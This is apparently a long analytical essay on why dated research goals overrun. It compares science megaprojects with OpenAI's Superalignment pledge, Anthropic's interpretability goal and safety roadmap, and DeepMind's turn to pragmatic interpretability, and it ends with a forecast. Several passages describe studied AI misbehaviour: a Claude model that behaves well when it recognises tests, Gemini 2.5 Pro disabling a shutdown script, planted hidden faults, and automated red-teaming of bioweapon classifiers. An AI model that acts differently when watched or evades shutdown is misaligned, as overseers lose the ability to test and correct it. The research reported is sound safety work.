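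Each of the six finalists received around €1.5 million to improve its roadmap, involve other researchers and look for support. This funding gave the judges more detailed plans to compare, but probably little new evidence about whether the hardest scientific steps would work. Frégnac told Horizons that winning such a contest may require a team to "promise the moon", whether or not it will deliver. He was describing deliberate exaggeration, which would add to the honest error in the table.

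It is hard to say how much either effect mattered in this case. A panel of 25 experts judged the finalists on more than ambition, and Graphene won with a more practical plan. The four losing projects never received flagship funding, so nobody knows whether they would have kept their promises better than the HBP did.

The Commission itself chose the subjects of its next two large programmes, quantum technology and batteries, and invited proposals within them. This removes the competition between grand visions, but researchers still compete for grants. In the first call for the Quantum Flagship, 140 consortia applied and 20 received funding.

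### Hirschman's hiding hand

If realistic plans rarely win funding, a funder that insisted on realism might fund fewer good projects. Hirschman made a similar argument in *Development Projects Observed* (1967), after studying 11 projects financed by the World Bank. He defended underestimating difficulties because he thought people also underestimate their own creativity, so the two errors can cancel out. He called this the "hiding hand" because it hides the difficulties.

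One of Hirschman's examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners relied on nearby bamboo forests, but the bamboo flowered and died soon after the mill opened. The operators found other supplies and began looking for faster-growing crops. Had the planners foreseen the loss of the bamboo, they might never have built the mill. The timing mattered to Hirschman's argument because people who have already spent a lot of money and effort have a strong reason to solve a problem instead of giving up.

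Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2016) tested the idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, using about 2,000 projects such as dams, railways and roads. They reasoned that if creativity usually rescues projects, benefits should exceed their forecasts by a larger percentage than costs do. This was true of only about one project in five. They argue that planners of the other projects failed to foresee low benefits as well as high costs, which is the planning fallacy on a large scale.

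The test is useful, but it is stricter than Hirschman's argument requires. Suppose planners expect a project to cost €100 million and bring benefits of €120 million, but it costs €150 million and brings €170 million. Costs are 50% above forecast and benefits only 42%, so under the test the project counts against Hirschman. Yet its benefits exceed its cost by €20 million, and planners who had known the true cost but not the true benefits would have rejected it, which is the situation Hirschman described.

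In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Lavagnon Ika (2018) made the broader criticism that Flyvbjerg's version of the test reduced Hirschman's idea to a comparison of costs and benefits and left out how people solve problems during a project. Ika's analysis of 161 World Bank projects suggested that the helpful kind of hiding hand might be common among them. Flyvbjerg maintained that the planning fallacy explains the evidence better. Records of finished projects can't settle part of the dispute, because they omit worthwhile projects that never started because of a realistic forecast.

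The HBP complicates both sides' arguments. It produced a detailed brain atlas and a research infrastructure, and O'Leary may be right that a modest proposal would not have won the money. But the researchers built the atlas and infrastructure instead of finding a creative way to simulate a human brain, and no one can know what other neuroscientists would have done with the same funds. Even if the HBP was worth starting, that would not make its dates more useful to people who relied on them.

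### Stage gates, independent review and public deadlines

A stage gate is a review that a project must pass to get money for its next phase, based on set criteria. Much of the evidence on stage gates comes from product development, where they are common. In a survey of product developers, Sethi and Iqbal (2008) found that strict, inflexible gates were associated with less learning during a project, and that this hurt novel products in particular (*Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products*). Strategic Computing had a similar problem when its engineers wrote narrow software to pass the next demonstration. A gate seems most useful when it tests the step that the rest of the plan depends on. A gate with criteria that are too easy or measure the wrong thing mostly adds paperwork.

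A psychology experiment offers some support for letting outsiders make the decision at a gate. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), business students played executives who divided research money between two parts of a company. When the part they had chosen did badly, they gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's choice did. The experiment was a game with no real money or careers at stake, but it suggests that the people who approved a programme are not the best ones to decide whether to stop it.

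Independent review works only if somebody acts on it. The HBP's mediation committee led to major changes, but hundreds of scientists had already threatened a boycott. Many NASA projects still run late despite GAO's annual reviews, so exposing delays is evidently not enough to prevent them, though they might be worse without the reviews. The neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget told Horizons that he would welcome an "independent and transparent audit" of the HBP to find out whether its research had been worthwhile.

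The evidence on deadlines comes mostly from small tasks. In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) paid 60 students to proofread three texts over three weeks. Students with fixed weekly deadlines found the most errors and were the least late, followed by those who set their own deadlines and then those with a single deadline at the end. Regular deadlines set by others therefore seem to help when the cause of delay is procrastination, but they are unlikely to help much when researchers don't know how to do the work.

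Making a deadline public adds pressure, and people may respond by working faster, asking for more resources, lowering the standard or redefining the goal. Celera's public challenge probably sped up the draft of the human genome, but the draft was also rough. There seems to be no good study comparing similar research programmes with and without public deadlines, so the net effect on delay is unknown. A public date still gives outsiders a baseline if the promise is specific enough to check. This baseline matters most for company roadmaps such as Anthropic's, where the same organisation sets the date, does the work and can declare success.

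## Dated goals in interpretability and alignment research since 2023

An AI company that sets its own research goals can drop one without asking a funder, and outsiders can often judge it only against the goal's original wording. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have published dated goals for alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and for interpretability, which could help show whether a model only appears to be aligned. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had an ambitious goal without a date and gave it up in 2025. The companies say they have met several of their goals. They have also delivered one late, reduced or replaced others, and abandoned the largest.

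### OpenAI's four-year goal

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI reasoned in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that developers aligned existing models by having people judge their answers, and that people would not be able to judge the work of a system much smarter than they are.

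Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align smarter systems. To check that this automated researcher was trustworthy, they would search automatically for problems in its behaviour and its internals. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models and test whether their methods detected them.

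In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that would convince the machine-learning and safety community. This test of completion was better than most in the field, because OpenAI could not pass it just by declaring success. But OpenAI didn't specify how many researchers it had to convince, and experts on AI safety often disagree.

Later that month, Leike worked backwards from the deadline in an interview with Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

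| Date | Leike's target in 2023 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Know which techniques could align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering | OpenAI had dissolved the team a year earlier |
| Mid-2026 | Automated alignment researcher mostly finished | In September 2026 OpenAI reported a more limited "research intern" |
| Mid-2027 | Core technical problems solved | Not yet due |

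This left about two years for all the research problems. Leike said he and his colleagues chose four years because they wanted a goal that was ambitious, felt achievable and would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. Of these reasons, only achievability concerns how long the work would take. They based the date largely on when the world might need the result, which is sensible for setting priorities but gives a poor estimate of how long the research will take.

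Leike also said the project would take longer than planned if AI models weren't capable enough to do the research, but that the danger would then be further off too. If the models were capable but the alignment research turned out to be harder than expected, he said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

The plan depended on automating almost everything. If AI systems do part of the work and take no time over it, the researchers' output grows by this factor:

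increase in output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work automated)

Automating half the work doubles the output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Leike wanted 99% or 99.9%. He expected AI to become good at designing and running ordinary machine-learning experiments without special effort from his team. The team would work on automating the harder task of deciding which experiments would advance alignment. If these decisions take up a tenth of researchers' time and people still have to make them, output can't rise more than tenfold, however fast AI does the rest.

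### The missing computing power

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten and a half months. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

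*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said the team never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI gave it a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and routinely rejected its requests for more. Five of the six said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman then returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

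A source also told Kahn that nobody had defined how to count the 20%, and gave three ways of reading it. The figures in the table are percentages of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, and the last row assumes 1% in each of the first three years.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
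| Most of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

Under the last reading, the team could receive almost nothing until the fourth year, and nobody could show before then that OpenAI had broken its promise. The pledge would also shrink relative to the company. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later.

*OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker report in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share of OpenAI's compute at 1–2%. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved the better hardware for profitable work.

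Most of these sources are anonymous, some may have spoken to both publications, and people who leave a company after a dispute may be bitter. But Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for compute, and the accounts agree that it got far less than 20%. If Murati did call the pledge unrealistic, it would be an unusually direct case of overpromising. Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which may suggest why a company might make such a promise.

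OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. In 2024 five US senators wrote to the company about its safety practices and asked it to describe the steps it was taking to provide the 20%. Senator Schatz's office published the letter. OpenAI answered that it would keep the promise "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

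The original announcement partly supports Altman's version of the pledge. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, and called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet", not the only recipient of the compute. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, so work on the safety of current products would count towards Altman's version but not the original.

Nobody can tell whether the team would have reached its goal with the full 20%. It worked for less than a quarter of its planned four years and published some research in that time, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company would emphasise testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical approaches to future ones. In practice they replaced the goal, so no overrun can be calculated for it.

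### The research intern

OpenAI's next dated goal was easier to check. In autumn 2025 the company said it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it reported that it had one. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI met this goal "according to its own metrics". The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) make the result plausible. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and success rates had generally risen since January. A stricter judge might have dated the achievement later, because more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention and the goal included no minimum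 success rate.

The intern is also not yet the automated researcher that Leike planned. High-level planning was still a very small part of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says the system could also work on alignment. If it arrives then and is good enough for Leike's purpose, it will have taken 56 months from July 2023 instead of the 36 he allowed, an overrun of about 56%. This comparison is generous because Leike also wanted the system to be safe to trust.

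OpenAI says it doesn't know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist since Sutskever left, went further in an essay published the same day. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki therefore did not consider the problem solved with about ten months left to meet OpenAI's four-year goal.

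### Amodei's goal for 2027

Anthropic has the best-known dated goal in interpretability. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which sets a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In the same essay, he also made a longer-term forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), developers could depend on interpretability to tell them what is wrong with a model, however advanced it is. He called this an "MRI for AI". He imagined a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, along with the model's general strengths and weaknesses.

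The two descriptions are similar, but the dates are at least two years apart. Perhaps Amodei meant the 2027 goal to be narrower, since finding most problems is a smaller task than diagnosing them in detail. Or the earlier date may be a target to motivate the staff, and the later one may be what he expected. It isn't clear from the essay which is right. His reason for hurrying was that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. As with Superalignment, the date seems to be based largely on when people would need the result.

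Several technical advances supported optimism in 2025. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers could use sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each matched a single concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Its researchers had also begun to trace circuits, the chains of features a model uses to reach an answer. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

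Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them. Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected there to be millions. Counting features is less informative than counting the bases of a genome, because nobody knows the total or has an agreed way to check that a feature's label is right, a problem Blue Brain also had with its simulated neurons.

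### What would count as meeting it

"Reliably", "most" and "problems" all need definitions before anyone can judge the 2027 goal. Researchers know how many flaws they plant in a model but not how many others it has, so they can't say what share of the total they have found.

In a test at Anthropic, one group gave a model a hidden fault and several other groups tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. But the investigators also had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions were close to a text search. A developer looking for an unknown fault would rarely have such obvious clues.

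A useful test would also need a comparison group. Suppose investigators examine 20 models with planted flaws and 20 clean ones:

| Investigators | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With interpretability tools | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| With ordinary tests only | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The first group found 80% of the flaws, which counts as "most". But its tools added only two discoveries and one false alarm, so a developer might reasonably conclude that interpretability had made little difference. The result could also be much worse for other kinds of flaw, as it was for most detectors in IARPA's TrojAI programme when they were tested on models from a different round.

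Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a test like this for the 2027 goal. In 2025, Amodei opposed making AI scans a legal requirement, partly because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say what Anthropic has to do by 2027 to meet its goal.

Interpretability has become part of Anthropic's routine checks. On 19 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that evidence from interpretability "is featured in all recent system cards", the reports it publishes with its models.

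The earlier testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 2025, shows why this can be valuable. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that represented this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

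This was a success for interpretability, because the ordinary tests had stopped working. It is less clear what the 8% measures, because the subtracted pattern may also have contained other concepts, and removing those could have caused some of the bad behaviour.

Anthropic's use of interpretability in every system card is good evidence that it finds the methods useful, but showing that they would catch most problems would require a detection rate. DARPA's Explainable AI programme similarly produced its demonstrations and reports on time but had no threshold for whether users understood the systems.

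### Google DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering

In 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely and would pursue whatever helped most with the safety of advanced AI, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. The earlier goal had no date, so the change doesn't count as a delay, but it matters for any forecast of when researchers will understand neural networks.

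The team gave two broad reasons. AI had advanced quickly, which brought new problems and new opportunities to study them, and the field had produced some useful results but was still far from complete reverse-engineering. The team now thinks the strongest argument is that the new approach seems likely to do more good.

One case study was sparse autoencoders, which took up much of the researchers' work in 2024. An autoencoder compresses a model's internal activity into a list of features and then tries to reconstruct the activity from the list. The researchers judged their progress by how accurate the reconstruction was for a given number of active features. They could improve this score, but they didn't know what level of accuracy would be good enough or what a better score would let them do.

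The team learned more when they tried to use the features in practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget specific knowledge also gave poor results. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's hidden goal, but the team decided this didn't justify the amount of effort the field was putting into them.

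The team now tries to tie its projects to proxy tasks, its term for measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet. One example is making Sonnet 4.5 stop recognising tests, since future models will probably be even better at recognising them. Another is extracting a secret that researchers have trained a model to keep. A proxy task can also be predicting what will happen when the researchers change a mechanism they think they understand.

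The researchers also try simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut down its computer before it finished a series of mathematics problems. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions rather than trying to preserve itself. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal activity.

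For exploratory work, the team recommends a time limit, after which researchers should show that an idea helps with some proxy task or drop it. Internally, it aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising. This is somewhat like a very short DARPA phase, with the same risk that people will work for the test. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches lies only when a model openly plans them, which would score well on an easy benchmark but miss lies told more carefully.

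### The case for the ambitious aim

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, is among those who still want to understand neural networks fully. He argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe a model's behaviour more faithfully, so it is too early to give up. He thinks knowing the mechanism matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be cooperating sincerely or biding its time.

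Other critics object to choosing research by its expected usefulness. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and they might have done something less important if they had needed results within ten years. These critics see the pragmatic turn as part of a wider loss of ambition, in which safety researchers settle for small reductions in risk because they no longer expect to solve the problem.

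Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress comes in small steps, and that small reductions in risk may add up to a large one. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and thinks some people should continue doing it, but expects too many researchers to choose it anyway because they enjoy it. Some long-standing sceptics of mechanistic interpretability think that even this concedes too much, and that the field should have seen years ago that full reverse-engineering wouldn't work.

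Much of the disagreement is about what is in the parts of a model that nobody can explain. The DeepMind team suspects that networks have some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. A partial understanding may be enough to catch dangerous tendencies if they are in the clear part, but if they can be in the messy part, methods that work on today's test cases could miss them. There isn't yet good evidence either way for very capable models.

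### Descoping or learning

DeepMind's change of direction was clearly a reduction from the goal of complete reverse-engineering, and the team admits that in a strict sense it has given up on that goal. But the team also tested its prediction about sparse autoencoders, found it largely wrong and published its reasons for changing course. Sticking to the original goal would have been more consistent but would probably have led to worse research.

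DeepMind's change of research goal is comparable to the Human Brain Project's shift from simulating a brain to building EBRAINS. In both cases the new goal was more achievable and probably more useful. But the Human Brain Project's leaders changed its goal after years of outside pressure, and its final assessors judged it mainly by the new one. DeepMind's researchers said openly what they were dropping, so readers can still compare their results with the original goal.

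A field that concentrates on detection may reach Amodei's goal sooner, because detecting problems doesn't require a complete account of how a model works. But he also wanted a scan that would find a wide range of problems, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Success on a list of proxy tasks would be weaker evidence that a scan could do this than a full understanding of the model would be.

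### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals, which it hopes will push different departments to cooperate. It keeps an archive of earlier goals and logs each change, so outsiders can see the original dates. By 19 October 2026, the log had 12 entries for the year.

| Outcome | Logged in 2026 | Goal and what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 2 April | Chose and started two long-term "moonshot" security projects |
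| Completed | 2 April | Finished an internal report on data retention |
| Completed | 8 July | Published a policy framework, due on 1 July |
| Completed early | 19 October | Automated red-teaming, due on 1 January 2027 |
| "Broadly achieved" | 19 October | First phase of the moonshot projects |
| Date moved | 5 May | The same first phase, from 15 May to 30 September |
| Not renewed | 5 May | No further dated goal for data retention |
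| Retired | 19 October | Alignment goal, due on 1 October |
| Wording changed | 10 July | Deadline for updating the public version of Claude's constitution |
| Error corrected | 29 July | Moonshot date wrongly given as 15 September |
| Goals added | 19 October | Physical security of data centres, and platform security |
| Goals added | 19 October | Two policy proposals |

The table counts changes rather than goals, and four of the 12 changes are from the moonshot projects. Five entries record some kind of completion, but one of these was for choosing projects and another was for finishing an internal report, which are both much easier to schedule than a research result.

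Anthropic moved the first phase of its moonshot projects back by 138 days because it wanted the staff to work on a broader set of security improvements first. Counted from 2 April, when it reported having started the projects, the original plan allowed 43 days and the new date allowed 181, an overrun of 321%. The percentage is large mainly because the original plan was short, so it is more useful to describe the delay as four and a half months. Measured against the revised date, the overrun would be close to zero.

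The result was also a little smaller than planned. Anthropic built prototypes of its main systems as they would look under extreme security, but chose not to focus on the matching physical controls "in favor of other work". For the second project, it built a tool that checks whether an answer came from a particular model. It renamed this work from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it decided the original approach was narrower than necessary.

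Red-teaming a system means attacking it to find its weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders through a bug bounty to look for ways around its safeguards, and it aimed to build a method that would outperform the hundreds of participants combined. It tested an automated system on eight questions from the bounty and three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounty.

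This goal is the clearest success in the log, and Anthropic reported meeting it more than ten weeks early. It fits the pattern of the Human Genome Project, since the company could count its results and already had a human standard for comparison. But in May Anthropic had described the goal as a method for red-teaming its systems against misuse in general, and the published comparison covers only biological weapons. The actual test was whether the findings were better than the bounty's "in aggregate", and that was for the company to judge.

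Claude's constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic's alignment goal for 1 October was to keep the public version up to date, systematically check its training data against the document, and assess its models' behaviour with help from interpretability. The company also promised to test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. On 19 October it retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would work best for alignment.

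Anthropic did much of what it had promised. It assessed its models against the constitution and published evidence from interpretability. It also tested its arguments on misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It stopped the regular checks of training data because a representative sample had revealed nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later repeat flagged nothing either.

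That is a reasonable way to save effort, but a check that finds nothing could be redundant or too weak. Planting bad examples in the data and seeing whether the check caught them would help distinguish the two. Anthropic doesn't mention doing this. The July change to the constitution's deadline also gave the company more time. The 90 days for publishing an update used to start when the company made the change internally, and now start when it deploys a model trained on the update.

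### Who decides whether a company has met its goal

Anthropic has said it will try to avoid making its goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It never gives that reason in its log. It cites other priorities, other internal processes and a check that added nothing. These reasons may all be true, but a company, like the managers who told GAO why they had rebaselined, has little incentive to volunteer that it couldn't do the work. Anthropic's staff, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can read an unredacted version of the roadmap, so they have more information than the public does.

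In 2023, Leike told Filan that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI because it wasn't independent, and that "it's so easy to convince yourself of all kinds of things" when you have an incentive to believe them. He wanted outsiders to assess whether the alignment work had succeeded. He and Sutskever have since left OpenAI, and it is unclear who there would announce in July 2027 that the company had missed the four-year goal.

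Amodei's 2027 interpretability goal appears in neither the May nor the October version of Anthropic's public roadmap. The roadmap's alignment section has had no target date since the company retired its alignment goal. The October version still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the things Anthropic expects to be doing consistently by the time AI can automate large research teams, which it thinks could happen as soon as early 2027. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators could judge whether a goal like Amodei's has been met, but only once someone has decided what they should measure.

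## Estimating a date for interpretability from this evidence

Amodei wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. The forecast below applies the overrun data to that goal. It is only an illustration because several of its inputs are guesses, and it is mainly useful for showing how much the estimated date depends on each of them.

### How many programmes delivered their first goal

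The table lists ten programmes that have ended or that their sponsors have abandoned. For the two brain-simulation projects, the standard is what their founder promised the public, not their more cautious grant documents.

| Programme | Original goal | Delivered as first stated? |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Sequence of the human genome | Yes |
| TrojAI | Trojan detectors that reach a set score | Yes, for image classifiers |
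| Graphene Flagship | Graphene technology ready for industry | Mostly, by its director's account |
| MICrONS | A map of mouse cortex, and better AI based on it | Only the map |
| Explainable AI | Explanations that help users | Unknown, as there was no pass mark |
| Blue Brain Project | A simulated brain | No |
| Human Brain Project | A simulated human brain | No |
| Fifth Generation | Intelligent software and computers to run it | No, by most accounts |
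| Strategic Computing | General AI software for military uses | No |
| Superalignment | Solving the core problems of aligning superintelligence | No, OpenAI dissolved the team within a year |

Three successes out of ten is 30%, but ten cases are too few to take that figure literally. One standard correction starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and then updates on the results:

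estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (programmes + 2)

This gives 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. On the same assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is between 11% and 61%.

The estimate also depends on some debatable verdicts. It would be 17% if a strict judge accepted only the genome project, and 50% if a more generous one also accepted MICrONS and Explainable AI. The sample isn't random, since people keep records of famous successes and failures and forget ordinary programmes. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project shared a founder and a method, so counting them separately exaggerates the amount of evidence.

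The seven programmes without a clear success all needed at least one advance that nobody knew how to make when the planners set the dates. If interpretability belongs with them, the formula gives 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. But this grouping is easy to make once the results are known, and finding hidden faults resembles what TrojAI's teams did successfully with image classifiers, so 33% seems a fair starting point.

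The remaining 67% covers goals that Anthropic might shrink, replace or drop, and some of those could still be met later. Another organisation built driverless cars that carried passengers about 25 years after DARPA's date. Interpretability researchers work at many companies and universities, so the field is more likely to eventually reach the goal than any one programme is.

### Stretching the schedule

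Amodei published his goal in April 2025. "By 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by its end, which gives a planned duration of about 1.7 or 2.7 years. The next table shows both durations extended by the average overruns of SpaceX projects (40%), NASA missions (57%) and Little's software projects (100%).

| Overrun | If due at the start of 2027 | If due at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
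| 40% | August 2027 | January 2029 |
| 57% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 100% | August 2028 | August 2030 |

With the later deadline and NASA's average, the work takes 2.7 × 1.57, or about 4.2 years, and ends in mid-2029.

An argument for using SpaceX's lower figure is that a good interpretability tool could be reused on one model after another. Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute SpaceX's speed and low costs to building on a repeatable platform instead of designing each mission from scratch. But the difference between the two organisations' schedule overruns may be due to chance, and using the lower figure changes the later date by only about five months.

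A more serious problem is that extending the schedule by 57% makes sense only if the original date was based on how long the work would take. Amodei seems to have chosen 2027 largely because very powerful AI might exist by then. Adding 57% to the time until somebody needs a result gives little indication of when researchers can produce it. His longer-range forecast, of a reliable "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035, is later than almost every date in the table.

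The three successes also weren't late. The genome sequence came early, TrojAI's teams met their first target within months, and the Graphene Flagship ended when planned. Most of the programmes in serious trouble changed their goals rather than meeting them a few years late. If interpretability follows the same pattern, Anthropic will either roughly meet its goal near the original date or not meet it for a very long time. Mid-2029 would then fall between two quite different outcomes and not be an especially likely date.

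### How much time AI could save

In December 2026, mid-2029 is about 2.6 years away. AI now does part of the research, so the remaining work may go faster than past projects suggest. A simple formula for this is:

time left = R × [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

R is the time the work would take at the old pace, f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. If AI doubles the speed of half the work, then f = 0.5 and s = 2. The unassisted half still takes 1.3 years and the assisted half takes 0.65 years. The total is 1.95 years, which moves the date to November 2028.

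However fast the assisted half becomes, the other half still takes 1.3 years, so the date can't be earlier than about March 2028. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that programming output can at most double if half the work gets no faster and everything else has to wait for it. Not all his colleagues accept his modelling assumptions. Researchers can partly get around such a bottleneck, for example by running many small experiments instead of spending a week choosing one.

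#### How much faster the assisted work goes

The value s = 2 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR compared the rate at which Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with their earlier rate, using a combined index of benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). METR's other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

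METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that share. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Interpretability has fewer such tasks. However, the public figures may not be the best guide to METR's view, which rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

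Doubling overall progress probably requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out in steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. AI has sped up only the search for methods, so that search must be going perhaps two to three times as fast.
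2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, although programmers have misjudged such gains before. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

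For interpretability, s is probably closer to 10 than to 2 if teams mainly lack researchers' time. AI labour would help much less if they mainly lack computing power, as OpenAI's Superalignment team said it did.

Studies of individual research tasks also suggest that s could be well above 2 when somebody has already defined the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. On eight open-ended problems, the best model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead may be small. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that, but the models' final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months.

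In one study, Anthropic gave nine AI agents the alignment task of making a model perform as well as one trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) reported a broader test covering ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents at a time proposed training methods, tried them on small models and saw the scores. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, and still worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on each of those seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared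 with $150 for a person.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers also chose these problems partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these problems with tasks that have no objective score to improve, such as getting a model to reveal information it has but doesn't disclose. Much of interpretability is closer to the tasks without a score.

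#### How much of the work AI speeds up

There is less evidence about f. AI can already write code, run experiments and label features, but somebody still has to decide which explanations are worth testing and whether to believe them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured one of these judgements by asking AI models which of two safety research proposals was better. It kept only the 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had agreed fairly well. People matched the final labels an estimated 77% of the time and the best model 60%, where guessing gives 50%. The paper mentions detecting deception, one of the main things Amodei wants interpretability to do, as research that is hard to check because somebody has to work out what a model believes and intends.

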